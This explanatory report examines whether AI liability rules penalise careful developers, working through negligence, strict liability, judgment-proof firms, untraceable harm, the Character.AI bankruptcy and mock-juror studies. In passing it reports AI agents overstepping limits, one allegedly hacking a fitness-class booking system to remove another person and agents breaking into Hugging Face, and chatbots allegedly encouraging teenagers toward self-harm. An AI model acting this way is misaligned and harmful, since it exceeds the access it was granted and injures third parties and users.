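# Does blame for AI failures fall on careful developers and favour reckless ones?

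## What has to be shown, and the concepts needed

Liability law determines who must compensate whom when an activity causes harm. Much of that law is unsettled for artificial intelligence. Few statutes address AI directly, so people who believe an AI system injured them mostly sue under older rules, which courts developed for careless conduct and faulty goods. In August 2026, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had contributed to deaths, mental distress or public danger. Legislators disagree about what to add. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament now want it back, while the centre-right does not, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026). In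 the United States, senators of both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

Supporters of liability expect it to make companies test AI systems more before releasing them. Some worry that it could lead companies to test less, if those that already test end up paying the most.

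Suppose two companies build similar AI systems. One spends six months testing, records the faults it finds, fixes most of them and releases the system with a warning about the rest. The other releases its system at once, without looking for faults. Both systems later fail in the same way and do the same amount of damage. The question is who pays, and how much. The company that tested can show a court what it did. But it also has a file, which the other company lacks, describing the fault that injured someone, and the injured person's lawyer can show that file to a jury.

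In this report, a careful developer takes the precautions warranted by the expected harm to others, which is the chance of harm multiplied by its size. A precaution is any costly step that lowers the chance or size of harm, including testing, safeguards and delay. A reckless developer skips precautions that cost less than the harm they would prevent. Both labels describe a developer's conduct in a particular release, not its reputation. The legal meaning of recklessness is narrower because it requires conscious disregard of a risk, so a developer that never looked for faults may be reckless as defined here but not legally reckless.

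### Three claims that need separate evidence

The worry combines three claims, and a person could accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The blame claim is that a careful developer bears more blame than a reckless one for a given harm. Good evidence for it would come from court awards or experiments in which the harm is the same and the precautions differ. A developer's total liability also depends on how many harms it causes. If six months of testing halves the number of failures, the careful developer has to pay more than twice as much per failure before its total liability exceeds the reckless developer's. It could therefore pay more in every case and still pay less over a year, at least before counting the cost of the testing.

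The deployment claim is that this difference changes what companies release. A company can be blamed unfairly and carry on as before, so the evidence has to show that a company changed its conduct because of the blame it expected. For example, it might have cut its testing, stopped keeping records, postponed a product or left a market to someone else.

The safety claim is that the change makes deployment less safe overall, which depends on what people use instead. If a careful developer withholds a medical system, patients may be no worse off if hospitals keep a method that works tolerably well, but they probably are worse off if hospitals buy an untested system. Supporting the claim therefore requires evidence of what people use instead, as well as evidence that careful companies hold back.

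### The liability rules

Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, lists what the victim must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation, and an injury of a kind that courts recognise, typically to body or property. Courts compare the developer's conduct with what a reasonably prudent developer would have done. Inexperience does not excuse a developer, and neither does following industry custom if the whole industry is lax, but a developer is not expected to adopt research that is not yet established in practice. It is still unclear what this standard requires for a general-purpose AI model. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, found little if any case law on the companies that build such models.

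Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. Courts mostly confine this rule to especially dangerous activities, such as using explosives. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to extend it to AI makers under current law, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful.

The standard comparison of strict liability and negligence comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2008). In his model, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. The total cost to society is *x* + *p(x)h*, and the best level of care, *x\**, minimises this sum. Under strict liability the injurer pays both parts of the sum, so it chooses *x\**. Under negligence, if courts set the standard of care at *x\**, an injurer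 that spends less must pay *h* after an accident, while one that spends *x\** owes nothing, so it again chooses *x\**. The rules differ in who bears the harm from accidents that still happen, which is the injurer under strict liability and the victim under negligence. That remaining harm could be large for AI agents, which act on websites and accounts with little supervision. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

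Product liability makes a manufacturer answer for harm from a defective product. The victim must prove the defect, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly counts software as a product and AI providers as manufacturers, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American courts still apply this strict liability to manufacturing defects, where an item was made incorrectly. For defects of design or warning, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate, which is close to the question of whether the maker took care.

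American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In a case against Character Technologies over the death of a teenage user, a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the company's app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the parties then settled before the court reached the merits. OpenAI still argues that ChatGPT is not a product, most recently in three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, as reported in Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

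Courts add punitive damages to compensation when conduct is especially blameworthy, to punish the defendant and deter others. Shavell gives a different reason for damages to exceed the harm, which is that some injurers escape liability. If victims hold only one injurer in four liable, damages of four times the harm make an injurer's expected payment equal to the harm.

In theory, then, negligence favours the careful developer, which owes nothing for the injuries it causes, while a careless rival owes full damages. van der Merwe and colleagues agree that, in practice, precautions make injuries rarer and make it less likely that a court will find the developer at fault for those that remain. But they add that fear of liability could discourage companies from investigating or documenting risks, since the record might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. Courts may also misjudge how much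 care a developer took, or set the standard above the sensible level, and Shavell's result holds only if they do neither. Anyone who claims that blame falls on careful developers and favours reckless ones therefore has to show where practice departs from the theory, and by how much.

### What "asymmetric risk tolerance" runs together

A company's attitude to risk, the share of the loss it would bear, and its ability to pay are three different things. People sometimes conflate them by describing the difference between the two companies as asymmetric risk tolerance.

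Suppose a company has a one in a hundred chance of causing $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $1 million, and a $400,000 precaution would remove the risk. If the company would bear the whole loss, it would pay up to $1 million to remove the risk if it is risk-neutral, and more if it is risk-averse, so it would buy the precaution in either case.

Suppose a company with the same neutral attitude to risk expects to bear only a quarter of any loss, perhaps because victims will struggle to trace the harm to it. Its expected loss is $250,000, so it skips the $400,000 precaution. Another company is legally liable for the full loss but owns only $20 million. It cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss is $200,000 and it skips the precaution too. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Liability beyond its assets does not deter it, because it could not pay.

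Nobody in this example is bold by temperament. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) assumes risk-neutral parties throughout its comparison of the two rules, which suggests that much of the subject can be worked out without mentioning temperament. The remedy also depends on why a company is reckless. Higher damages may influence a company that was escaping part of the loss, but they do nothing to one that has already run out of assets. That company would need insurance or a minimum of capital before the threat of liability had any effect. No liability rule is likely to change a founder's appetite for risk.

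Overconfidence also causes confusion, because from outside it looks just like a high tolerance for risk. A company convinced that its system is safe will release it early even if it dislikes risk and would bear the full loss. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like a winner's curse, in which the companies keenest to deploy are those that judge their own models safest, "however irrationally". The remedy for overconfidence, though, would be better information or a compulsory test.

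### Whose blame, and for harm to whom

A developer builds an AI system, and a deployer, such as a hospital, bank or government agency, puts it to use. One organisation can do both. When they are separate, they can differ in how careful they are. A hospital may supervise a poorly tested model closely, or ignore the warnings that came with a well-tested one. Dividing responsibility between them is hard, partly because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, victims have trouble tracing harm to a specific design choice when developers, application builders, deployers and users have all contributed to it. In discrimination suits, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. Elsewhere, their contract may determine the division. A large developer with good lawyers could pass much of its liability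 to the businesses that buy from it, so the party named in a court judgment may not be the one that bore the cost.

Legal liability is also distinct from public blame. A court can order a company to pay when hardly anyone has heard of the case, and a company can lose customers, staff and political goodwill over an accident for which no court would hold it liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how far ordinary intuitions about fault can differ from what the law permits. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in scenarios involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and to divide fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system itself. About 36% of them blamed the AI system, which cannot be a defendant or pay anybody. When the researchers ruled the system out, its share often moved to the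 victim or the user instead of the deployer. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the relevant answers, depending on how one counts. The experiment suggests that some blame never reaches any company, but it leaves the blame claim open because it did not compare careful deployers with careless ones and treated developer and deployer as a single party.

Unlike third parties, customers who know that a product is risky will pay less for it, so the market can reward safety even without liability, as Shavell points out. But customers may not know how risky an AI system is. In twelve cases that a California court coordinated in February 2026, plaintiffs allege that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing and that the product caused psychological harm to them or their relatives, according to the National Law Review.

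Third parties aren't buying anything from the developer, so they have no price to bargain over. Axios describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Victims like these depend mostly on the law, which protects them unevenly. In common-law countries a developer owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, customer or not. The new European directive compensates only natural persons, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on some other rule. The directive also excludes property that people use solely for professional purposes.

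### Four tests for a policy

A policy can make AI companies pay more without helping careful developers compete with reckless ones. Whether it helps them depends on how it changes the cost gap, which is the careful developer's spending on precautions plus its expected liability, minus the same two costs for the reckless developer. A positive gap favours the reckless developer.

1. Does it raise the reckless developer's expected cost? A larger penalty counts only to the extent that victims can prove their case and the developer has the money.
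2. Does it lower the careful developer's cost? A policy can do this by protecting test records from use in court, say, or by making clear in advance how much testing is enough. If it adds the same amount to both developers' costs, the gap stays where it was.
3. Whom does it fail to reach? The European directive, for example, exempts free and open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. Other policies may miss foreign companies, or users who alter a model after its release.
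4. What new distortion does it create? If meeting a fixed standard gives a developer immunity, van der Merwe and colleagues expect less effort beyond that standard, and they fear that safety practice could ossify while knowledge of AI safety is still young.

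## Working out what each developer stands to pay

The cost gap between two developers depends on what each spends on precautions and what each can expect to pay in damages. To work out the expected damages, start with the chance that the system causes harm. Multiply it by the chance that victims trace the harm to the developer and prove their case, because otherwise the developer pays nothing. Then multiply by the damages, or by the developer's assets if those are smaller, because a company can't pay out more than it has. Adding the cost of the precaution gives the developer's expected cost:

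expected cost = *c* + *p* × *d* × min(*D*, *A*)

Here *c* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the chance of harm, *d* the chance that victims trace and prove it, *D* the damages, and *A* the assets a court could reach, including any insurance. A developer that wants to keep its costs down works out the sum with and without the precaution and picks the cheaper option.

The formula assumes that the developer is risk-neutral. It also leaves out legal fees, lost customers and the profit from reaching the market before a rival, any of which could be large.

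### A $1 billion harm and a $10 million precaution

Suppose an AI system has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm to third parties, and $10 million of testing and safeguards would cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm would fall from $20 million to $5 million, so the precaution would prevent $15 million of expected harm for $10 million. A developer that skips it is reckless in the sense defined above.

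Assume for now that victims can always trace the harm and prove their case. Under strict liability, a developer rich enough to pay in full expects to pay $20 million if it skips the precaution. It therefore takes the precaution, because it then expects to pay $10 million for the testing and $5 million for the accidents that still happen, or $15 million in total.

A developer with only $100 million in assets faces the same rule in the same court, but can lose at most $100 million. It expects to pay 2% of that, or $2 million, without the precaution and $10.5 million with it, so it skips the precaution.

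The rich, careful developer's cost is $15 million and the poor, reckless one's is $2 million, a gap of $13 million in the reckless developer's favour. A court would order either of them to pay the same $1 billion for the same accident, but the poor developer couldn't pay that much. The gap comes from that inability to pay, not from anyone blaming the careful developer more.

The careful developer's greater wealth accounts for $4.5 million of the $13 million difference. It expects to pay that much more because it can compensate the victims of accidents that its precautions failed to prevent. If it had just $100 million, like its reckless rival, it would expect to pay $10.5 million, still $8.5 million more than the rival.

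### Why negligence should favour the careful developer

American lawyers often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand. In a 1947 case about whether the owner of a barge in New York harbour should have kept an attendant aboard, he compared the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Under the formula, an owner who skips a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *PL*. Economists usually take *P* to be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of an accident. In the example, *B* is $10 million and *PL* is 1.5% of $1 billion, or $15 million, so a court that applies the formula correctly would find a developer that skipped the precaution negligent and clear one that took it.

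Under negligence, the careful developer owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so its expected cost is the $10 million precaution. A careless developer that can pay in full still expects to pay $20 million. Taking the precaution saves $10 million under negligence but only $5 million under strict liability. Both rules lead a solvent developer to take care, as in Shavell's model, but under negligence the developer can misjudge the figures by more and still find the precaution worthwhile.

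The advantage shrinks if courts are strict about causation. A quarter of the careless developer's accidents would have happened even with the precaution, since 0.5% is a quarter of 2%. If a court could identify those accidents, it would excuse the developer from paying for them. The careless developer's expected cost would then fall to $15 million, and the saving from taking care would again be $5 million. Often, though, courts will be unable to identify them.

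If courts wrongly found the careful developer negligent every time, it would pay $15 million, the same as under strict liability and $5 million less than its careless rival. So, for two solvent developers in this example, misjudging the level of care can't by itself make the careful one pay more overall. For that to happen, the careful developer would also have to face larger damages for the same harm or be easier to sue.

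Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives a further reason to prefer negligence for developers of general-purpose models: negligence takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to people who don't pay for it. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm its model does to strangers but collects nothing for the good the model does them, so it may hold back a model that is worth releasing.

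A negligence rule reduces the cost gap between the careful developer and the rival with $100 million in assets from $13 million to $8 million, if courts clear the careful developer. It can't close the gap, because the precaution costs $10 million and the rival expects to pay only $2 million for skipping it.

### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models judgment-proof injurers, whose assets are smaller than the harm they may cause. They take too little care and engage in activities they should avoid altogether. Suppose a product would earn $12 million but carries a 2% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and no precaution can reduce that risk. A developer that could pay the full $1 billion expects to pay $20 million in damages and stays out, while one with only $100 million in assets expects to pay $2 million and goes ahead.

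The assets a developer needs before liability gives it a financial reason to take care depend on the rule. Under strict liability, the precaution in the main example lowers the chance of losing everything by 1.5 percentage points, which is worth $10 million only to a developer with about $667 million or more. Under negligence, a careful developer avoids the whole 2% chance, so assets of $500 million are enough. The threat of liability can therefore work under either rule on a developer with less than the full $1 billion.

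This advantage of negligence doesn't hold in every model. In *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, negligence produces more care than strict liability if care requires something other than money, such as effort, but less if care costs money. Much of the cost of testing an AI system is money spent on computing and staff.

A developer with few assets still has an incentive to take some precautions. The one with $100 million would pay up to about $1.5 million for the same reduction in risk, so it would run tests that cost less than that and skip those that cost more. It would also take as much care as a solvent company to prevent a $50 million harm, because it could pay for the damage. Limited assets weaken the incentive most for very large harms, and for smaller harms that add up to a large total.

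*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) discusses an objection that the economist T. Randolph Beard raised in 1990. When a company spends money on precautions, its victims can no longer collect that money. If an accident then bankrupts the company, it would have lost the money anyway, so the victims have in effect paid for part of the precaution. Limited assets can therefore subsidise care.

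The subsidy can be big enough to cause too much care. Suppose a company with $100 million has a 90% chance of causing $110 million of harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 50%. Without the precaution, the company expects to lose $90 million. With it, the company spends $50 million and has a 50% chance of losing its other $50 million, for an expected loss of $75 million. It therefore buys the precaution, even though spending the $50 million reduces the expected harm by only $44 million.

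That example works only if an accident is very likely. In the main example, a developer that spends $10 million on care has $90 million left and a 0.5% chance of losing it. The subsidy is 0.5% of $10 million, or $50,000, which is too small to change the result. Trout agrees with Shavell that the effect fades as accidents become rarer, and adds that it applies only to precautions that make harm less likely, not less severe. So Beard's objection is sound but gives little reassurance about rare AI disasters.

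The desire to stay in business may matter more. As Trout notes, a company that wants to survive will take more care as the risk of ruin from liability grows. Suppose the founders of the $100 million developer think it is worth $1 billion because of what it may earn later. A ruinous judgment would cost them $1 billion, even though the victims could collect only $100 million, so the founders would take the $10 million precaution. But a high valuation deters only people who would lose that value, and founders who can take their skills to another employer might not lose much.

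### Harm that victims cannot trace

A rich developer can also escape liability if nobody traces the harm back to it. Economists have often treated this as the same problem as insolvency. In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue for separating the two.

Suppose victims trace and prove only 30% of the harms, and the developer can pay in full. Under strict liability it expects to pay $6 million without the precaution and $11.5 million with it, so it skips the precaution despite its wealth. The precaution would be cheaper only if victims succeeded in more than two thirds of cases, or more than half under negligence. Multiplying the damages, as Shavell suggests, could make up for the untraced cases.

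The table gives expected costs in millions of dollars. For negligence, it assumes that courts clear any developer that took the precaution.

| Developer | Rule | Without precaution | With precaution | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, all harm traced | Strict liability | 20 | 15 | Take it |
| Can pay in full, all harm traced | Negligence | 20 | 10 | Take it |
| $100m in assets, all harm traced | Strict liability | 2 | 10.5 | Skip it |
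| $100m in assets, all harm traced | Negligence | 2 | 10 | Skip it |
| Can pay in full, 30% of harm traced | Strict liability | 6 | 11.5 | Skip it |
| Can pay in full, 30% of harm traced | Negligence | 6 | 10 | Skip it |
| $100m in assets, 30% of harm traced | Strict liability | 0.6 | 10.15 | Skip it |

Each row assumes that harm is equally easy to trace whether or not the developer took care. Harm may in fact be easier to trace to careful developers, which would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers are equally wealthy, but the careful one's test records let victims prove every case against it, while victims of its secretive rival succeed 30% of the time. Under strict liability, the careful developer expects to pay $15 million and the rival $6 million.

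The 30% is only an illustration, and the result doesn't depend on a figure that low. The reckless developer stands to pay less once more than a quarter of the harms it causes go unproven. Under negligence, that threshold rises to half if courts clear the careful developer. A modest difference in evidence can therefore cancel the financial advantage of taking care.

### Which AI companies could pay

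Trout asks whether AI developers could survive a liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, not as an estimate of the harm AI might do. As of July 2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets and annual revenues in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He thinks $20 billion is extremely unlikely to exceed what any of them could pay.

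Smaller companies looked much weaker. Trout put annual revenue at about $30 million for Mistral, $100 million for Cohere and $2 billion for Anthropic, and none of the three made a profit. Investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion and Mistral at about $6 billion. But such companies mostly own algorithms, brands and know-how, which creditors may struggle to sell. Their staff can also leave, and California, where much of the industry works, doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining competitors.

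Some of these figures quickly went out of date. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. That single round exceeded Trout's whole hypothetical liability, though a developer may soon spend such money on computing, leaving it unavailable to compensate victims. Liability on this scale now threatens the largest companies even less. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI in 2026, and $20 billion is less than 3% of that.

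Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer, and his article recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks. The company did not fund the research. An insurer would also have little reason to invent his finding about the largest firms, because it weakens the best-known argument for making them buy cover. He thinks other problems, such as competition and overconfidence, distort these firms' decisions more.

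Developers' existing insurance probably doesn't much change what they would pay after a disaster. According to Trout, brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI harms seen so far, but the policies almost certainly exclude failures of critical infrastructure and cap the payment for any single claim.

So the judgment-proof problem mainly concerns smaller developers, unless the harm is far above $20 billion. Small developers aren't necessarily reckless, and a rich company can be reckless for other reasons. But the threat of damages is weakest for developers with the least money, and a new company that builds on someone else's model may have hardly any.

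### Evidence from oil wells and factories

Researchers have tested the theory in industries that pollute, where companies have been dodging clean-up bills for decades.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied what happened as American companies became liable for diseases that appear years after exposure to dangerous substances. A large company could protect itself by leaving the dangerous work to a small one with little to lose. They compared industries with different levels of hazard and estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the American economy by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. The study counts companies but doesn't measure how carefully they worked, and small firms might have entered hazardous industries for other reasons. Still, it suggests that tougher liability can change who does the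 dangerous work without making it safer.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) provides a cleaner test by comparing the Texas oil and gas industry before and after the state began requiring producers to post bonds in the early 2000s. A bond is a third party's guarantee that money will be available if the producer goes bankrupt and leaves its wells for the state to plug. The producer pays a premium for the bond, so it now had to pay every year for a cost it could once escape through bankruptcy. An earlier version of the study found that about 6% of producers left the market immediately, mostly small ones with worse environmental records, and that the smallest 80% of those that stayed cut their oil production by about 4%. Environmental outcomes improved substantially among small firms, and most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records.

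That last result bears on the safety claim because it shows which firms replaced those that left. In Texas, making small producers face their costs shifted business towards more careful companies, though some expensive production stopped. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that such rules may have the same side effect, shutting out poorer firms whose work is worth doing.

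Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up after its subsidiaries. Lower courts had been applying different tests, so the ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others. Akey and Appel compared subsidiaries across these areas and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where parents had gained protection. The subsidiaries seem to have invested less in pollution controls, since their production didn't rise to match. A rich parent can therefore own a judgment-proof subsidiary, and an AI company's total wealth may be a poor guide to the assets available to pay claims over a particular product.

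These studies are good evidence that the judgment-proof problem affects real companies, but they also suggest that the worked example exaggerates it. In the example, the developer either takes one large precaution or takes none, whereas real companies can adjust many small ones. An increase of 5% to 9% in emissions suggests that companies reduced their care rather than abandoned it. The numbers shouldn't be applied to AI in any case, because regulators know where the oil wells are and roughly what it costs to plug them, while nobody has a comparable list of the harms an AI system might cause.

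### Character.AI: a claim meets thin assets

Character.AI, the app in the product liability case described earlier, lets people talk to chatbots that play celebrities and fictional characters. Two former Google employees launched it in 2021, and within about a year and a half it was valued at $1 billion. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, Character Technologies, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families then brought claims that the app had shown their children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence. In early 2026 the company agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

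On 12 October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets it keep operating while a court supervises a sale (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). It declared assets of between $50 million and $100 million. Its debts exceeded $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The poor developer in the worked example has $100 million, at least as much as the company declared in assets.

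The company gave legal trouble as only one of several reasons for its bankruptcy. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) it blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports that, in court papers, the company wrote that high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had contributed to its shortage of cash. The company was pointing to claims that it might have to pay, and did not name a court judgment that it had been unable to pay.

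Character.ai's accounts suggest that it would have been in trouble even without its legal costs. Computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to the chief executive's declaration (reported by the news site 404 Media and cited in Bot Mutiny). By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and moving to cheaper models. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described its legal costs as a contributing factor but conceded that the business was unsustainable even without them. The bankruptcy is therefore weak evidence that liability drives AI companies out of business.

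Character.ai's bankruptcy is better evidence of how much a victim could recover from a developer that is short of money. At the auction of its assets, the investment vehicle Smirks and Pangs won the app with a bid of a little over $32 million, and Disney won with a $20 million bid, mainly for a licence to some of the technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the bid for the app is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). If the court approves both sales after a hearing on 7 and 8 December, they will bring in about $45 million in cash, but the company owes more than $50 million. Someone with a new $1 billion claim would have to share that cash with the other creditors.

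Delay makes things worse for victims. Losses of $8 million to $9 million a month would use up $50 million to $100 million in about six months to a year, and Garcia's case took more than a year to settle. The formula counts the assets a company still has when it must pay, and a start-up that is losing money may have far less by then than when it released the product.

Most of the people who made the early decisions had left by then. Both founders had returned to Google, which Garcia had also sued. Karandeep Anand, whom the company hired as chief executive in 2025 to improve its reputation on safety, left for Disney the month before the filing. Investors may have lost nearly everything, but a founder who expects to get a job at a larger company has less reason to fear a ruinous judgment.

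The settlements did not decide whether Character Technologies was reckless. State attorneys general allege that it marketed the app as harmless entertainment while knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). After the lawsuits, the company directed users to mental health resources and barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its bots. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general told the court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Such conditions could bind the app's new owner even if no money is left for damages.

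## Whether precaution and disclosure add to blame or reduce it

A careful developer's test records can help a plaintiff, mainly by raising the risk of punitive damages when the developer found a fault and left it in place. Negligence doesn't require knowledge of the fault, so a developer can't avoid liability for negligence by not testing. But American states mostly reserve punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of other people's safety. That is hard to prove for a fault the developer never discovered, unless its emails show that it avoided looking.

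Publishing safety promises can also expose companies to liability. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that when AI companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that those standards amount to reasonable care. Their main example is the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The framework's supplement on generative AI suggests having a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues say many leading developers don't appear to have such a plan and could therefore face negligence claims.

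But a developer that promises nothing may face the same claims. In a 1932 case that Kierans and colleagues cite, a court found a tugboat owner negligent for lacking a working radio receiver, although most owners didn't have one. A court could likewise treat the NIST framework as reasonable practice for companies that never endorsed it. A promise adds most to a company's legal risk when it goes beyond reasonable care. If three months of testing would have been reasonable, a developer that promises six months and does four has broken its word, even though it tested for longer than a rival that promised nothing and did three.

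Logs and voluntary reports can connect a system to an injury that nobody would otherwise have traced to it. One such report was Anthropic's disclosure in October 2026 that its Claude model had taken unintended actions on real websites. In the worked example, a difference in traceability alone made the careful developer pay more under strict liability. The law does little to correct this. American courts can punish a company for destroying records once it expects a lawsuit, but they generally can't punish it for never having made them, unless some other rule required them. Logs can also clear a developer, for instance by showing that a user had switched off a safeguard.

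### Rules that protect care

The reasonable-care defence is the main protection for careful developers. In a negligence case, records that prove a developer knew about a risk may also prove that the developer responded sensibly.

A second rule, Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, stops plaintiffs from using a repair made after an injury to prove negligence or a defect. Without it, a company might leave a fault alone for fear that fixing it would look like an admission of fault. But a plaintiff can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that it was feasible if the company denies that, and many courts don't extend the rule to the investigation that led to the repair. The rule also doesn't cover repairs made before the plaintiff's injury, which matters for software that changes every few weeks. If a company releases a fix in May, someone hurt in June while still using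 the old version can use the fix to help prove negligence or a defect.

The conscious-disregard standard for punitive damages should protect a developer that found a fault and fixed it, and it gives some protection to one that never looked for faults. For a developer that found a fault and reasonably decided it wasn't worth fixing, protection depends on jurors accepting its reasons.

### How mock jurors treated companies that weighed risk against cost

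W. Kip Viscusi, an economist at Vanderbilt University, thinks jurors often reject such reasons. His *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) begins with two verdicts. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a Chevrolet Malibu caught fire and badly burned its passengers. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler over the death of a six-year-old boy, who was thrown from a minivan when its rear door opened. In both cases the plaintiffs used the company's own analysis of risks and costs against it. The trial judge cut the GM award to about $1.1 billion, and an appeals court threw out the Chrysler award.

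GM is a poor example of a careful company. It estimated the benefit of a safer fuel tank at about $2.40 per car, well below the $8.59 that plaintiffs gave as the cost of moving the tank, but it valued each life at only $200,000. Viscusi (2015) calculates in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that the benefit comes to $77 per car with the $7 million per life that economists were then using. GM had skipped a precaution that was well worth taking, so a jury would have had good reason to blame it even without hearing about the analysis.

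Viscusi's experiment separates the analysis from the decision. He gave each of 489 people eligible for jury service one version of a case about a car with a dangerous electrical system. In the main versions, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths for $40 million, or $4 million per life, and chose not to. A court had already awarded each victim's family $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much. A follow-up with 206 people tested two more versions.

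| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought any risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, the compensation paid | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the US road safety agency did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company didn't use (follow-up) | 89% | $3 million |
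| Analysis, with an explanation that similar studies had led to safety improvements (follow-up) | 76% | $1 million |

The median award against the company that followed the government's method was ten times that against the company that did no analysis. Viscusi suspects that jurors anchored on the company's $3 million figure, and that those who wanted to send a message chose a higher number.

This experiment is the best evidence for the blame claim, because the harm is the same in every version. It shows that jurors punish a company for calculating the value of lives and then leaving a risk in place. It doesn't show that they punish precautions, because no company in the experiment made the design change. The penalty also disappeared when the company explained what its other analyses had achieved. Valuing a life at $3 million, as the experiment did, favours the company. At the $7 million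 Viscusi himself prefers, a change costing $4 million per life was worth making, so jurors who wanted to punish the company may not have been so unreasonable.

The psychologist Robert MacCoun accepted the findings, but argued in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that experiments of this kind can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in real trials. Jurors may also reject the premise that a company may trade lives against money, which would be a disagreement about values rather than a mistake. In *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, a discussion of the book that collected this research, which ExxonMobil had partly funded, Feigenson (2003) similarly argues that jurors might reasonably expect a company to take any practical precaution unless its cost is out of proportion to the risk. When Viscusi gave about 90 judges a different set of cases, in which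 the precaution always cost more than it saved, about 30% of the judges also awarded punitive damages.

Real juries award punitive damages much less often than Viscusi's participants did. Feigenson cites a study of 74 American counties, mostly from the late 1980s, in which plaintiffs were awarded punitive damages in 8.6% of the product liability cases they won.

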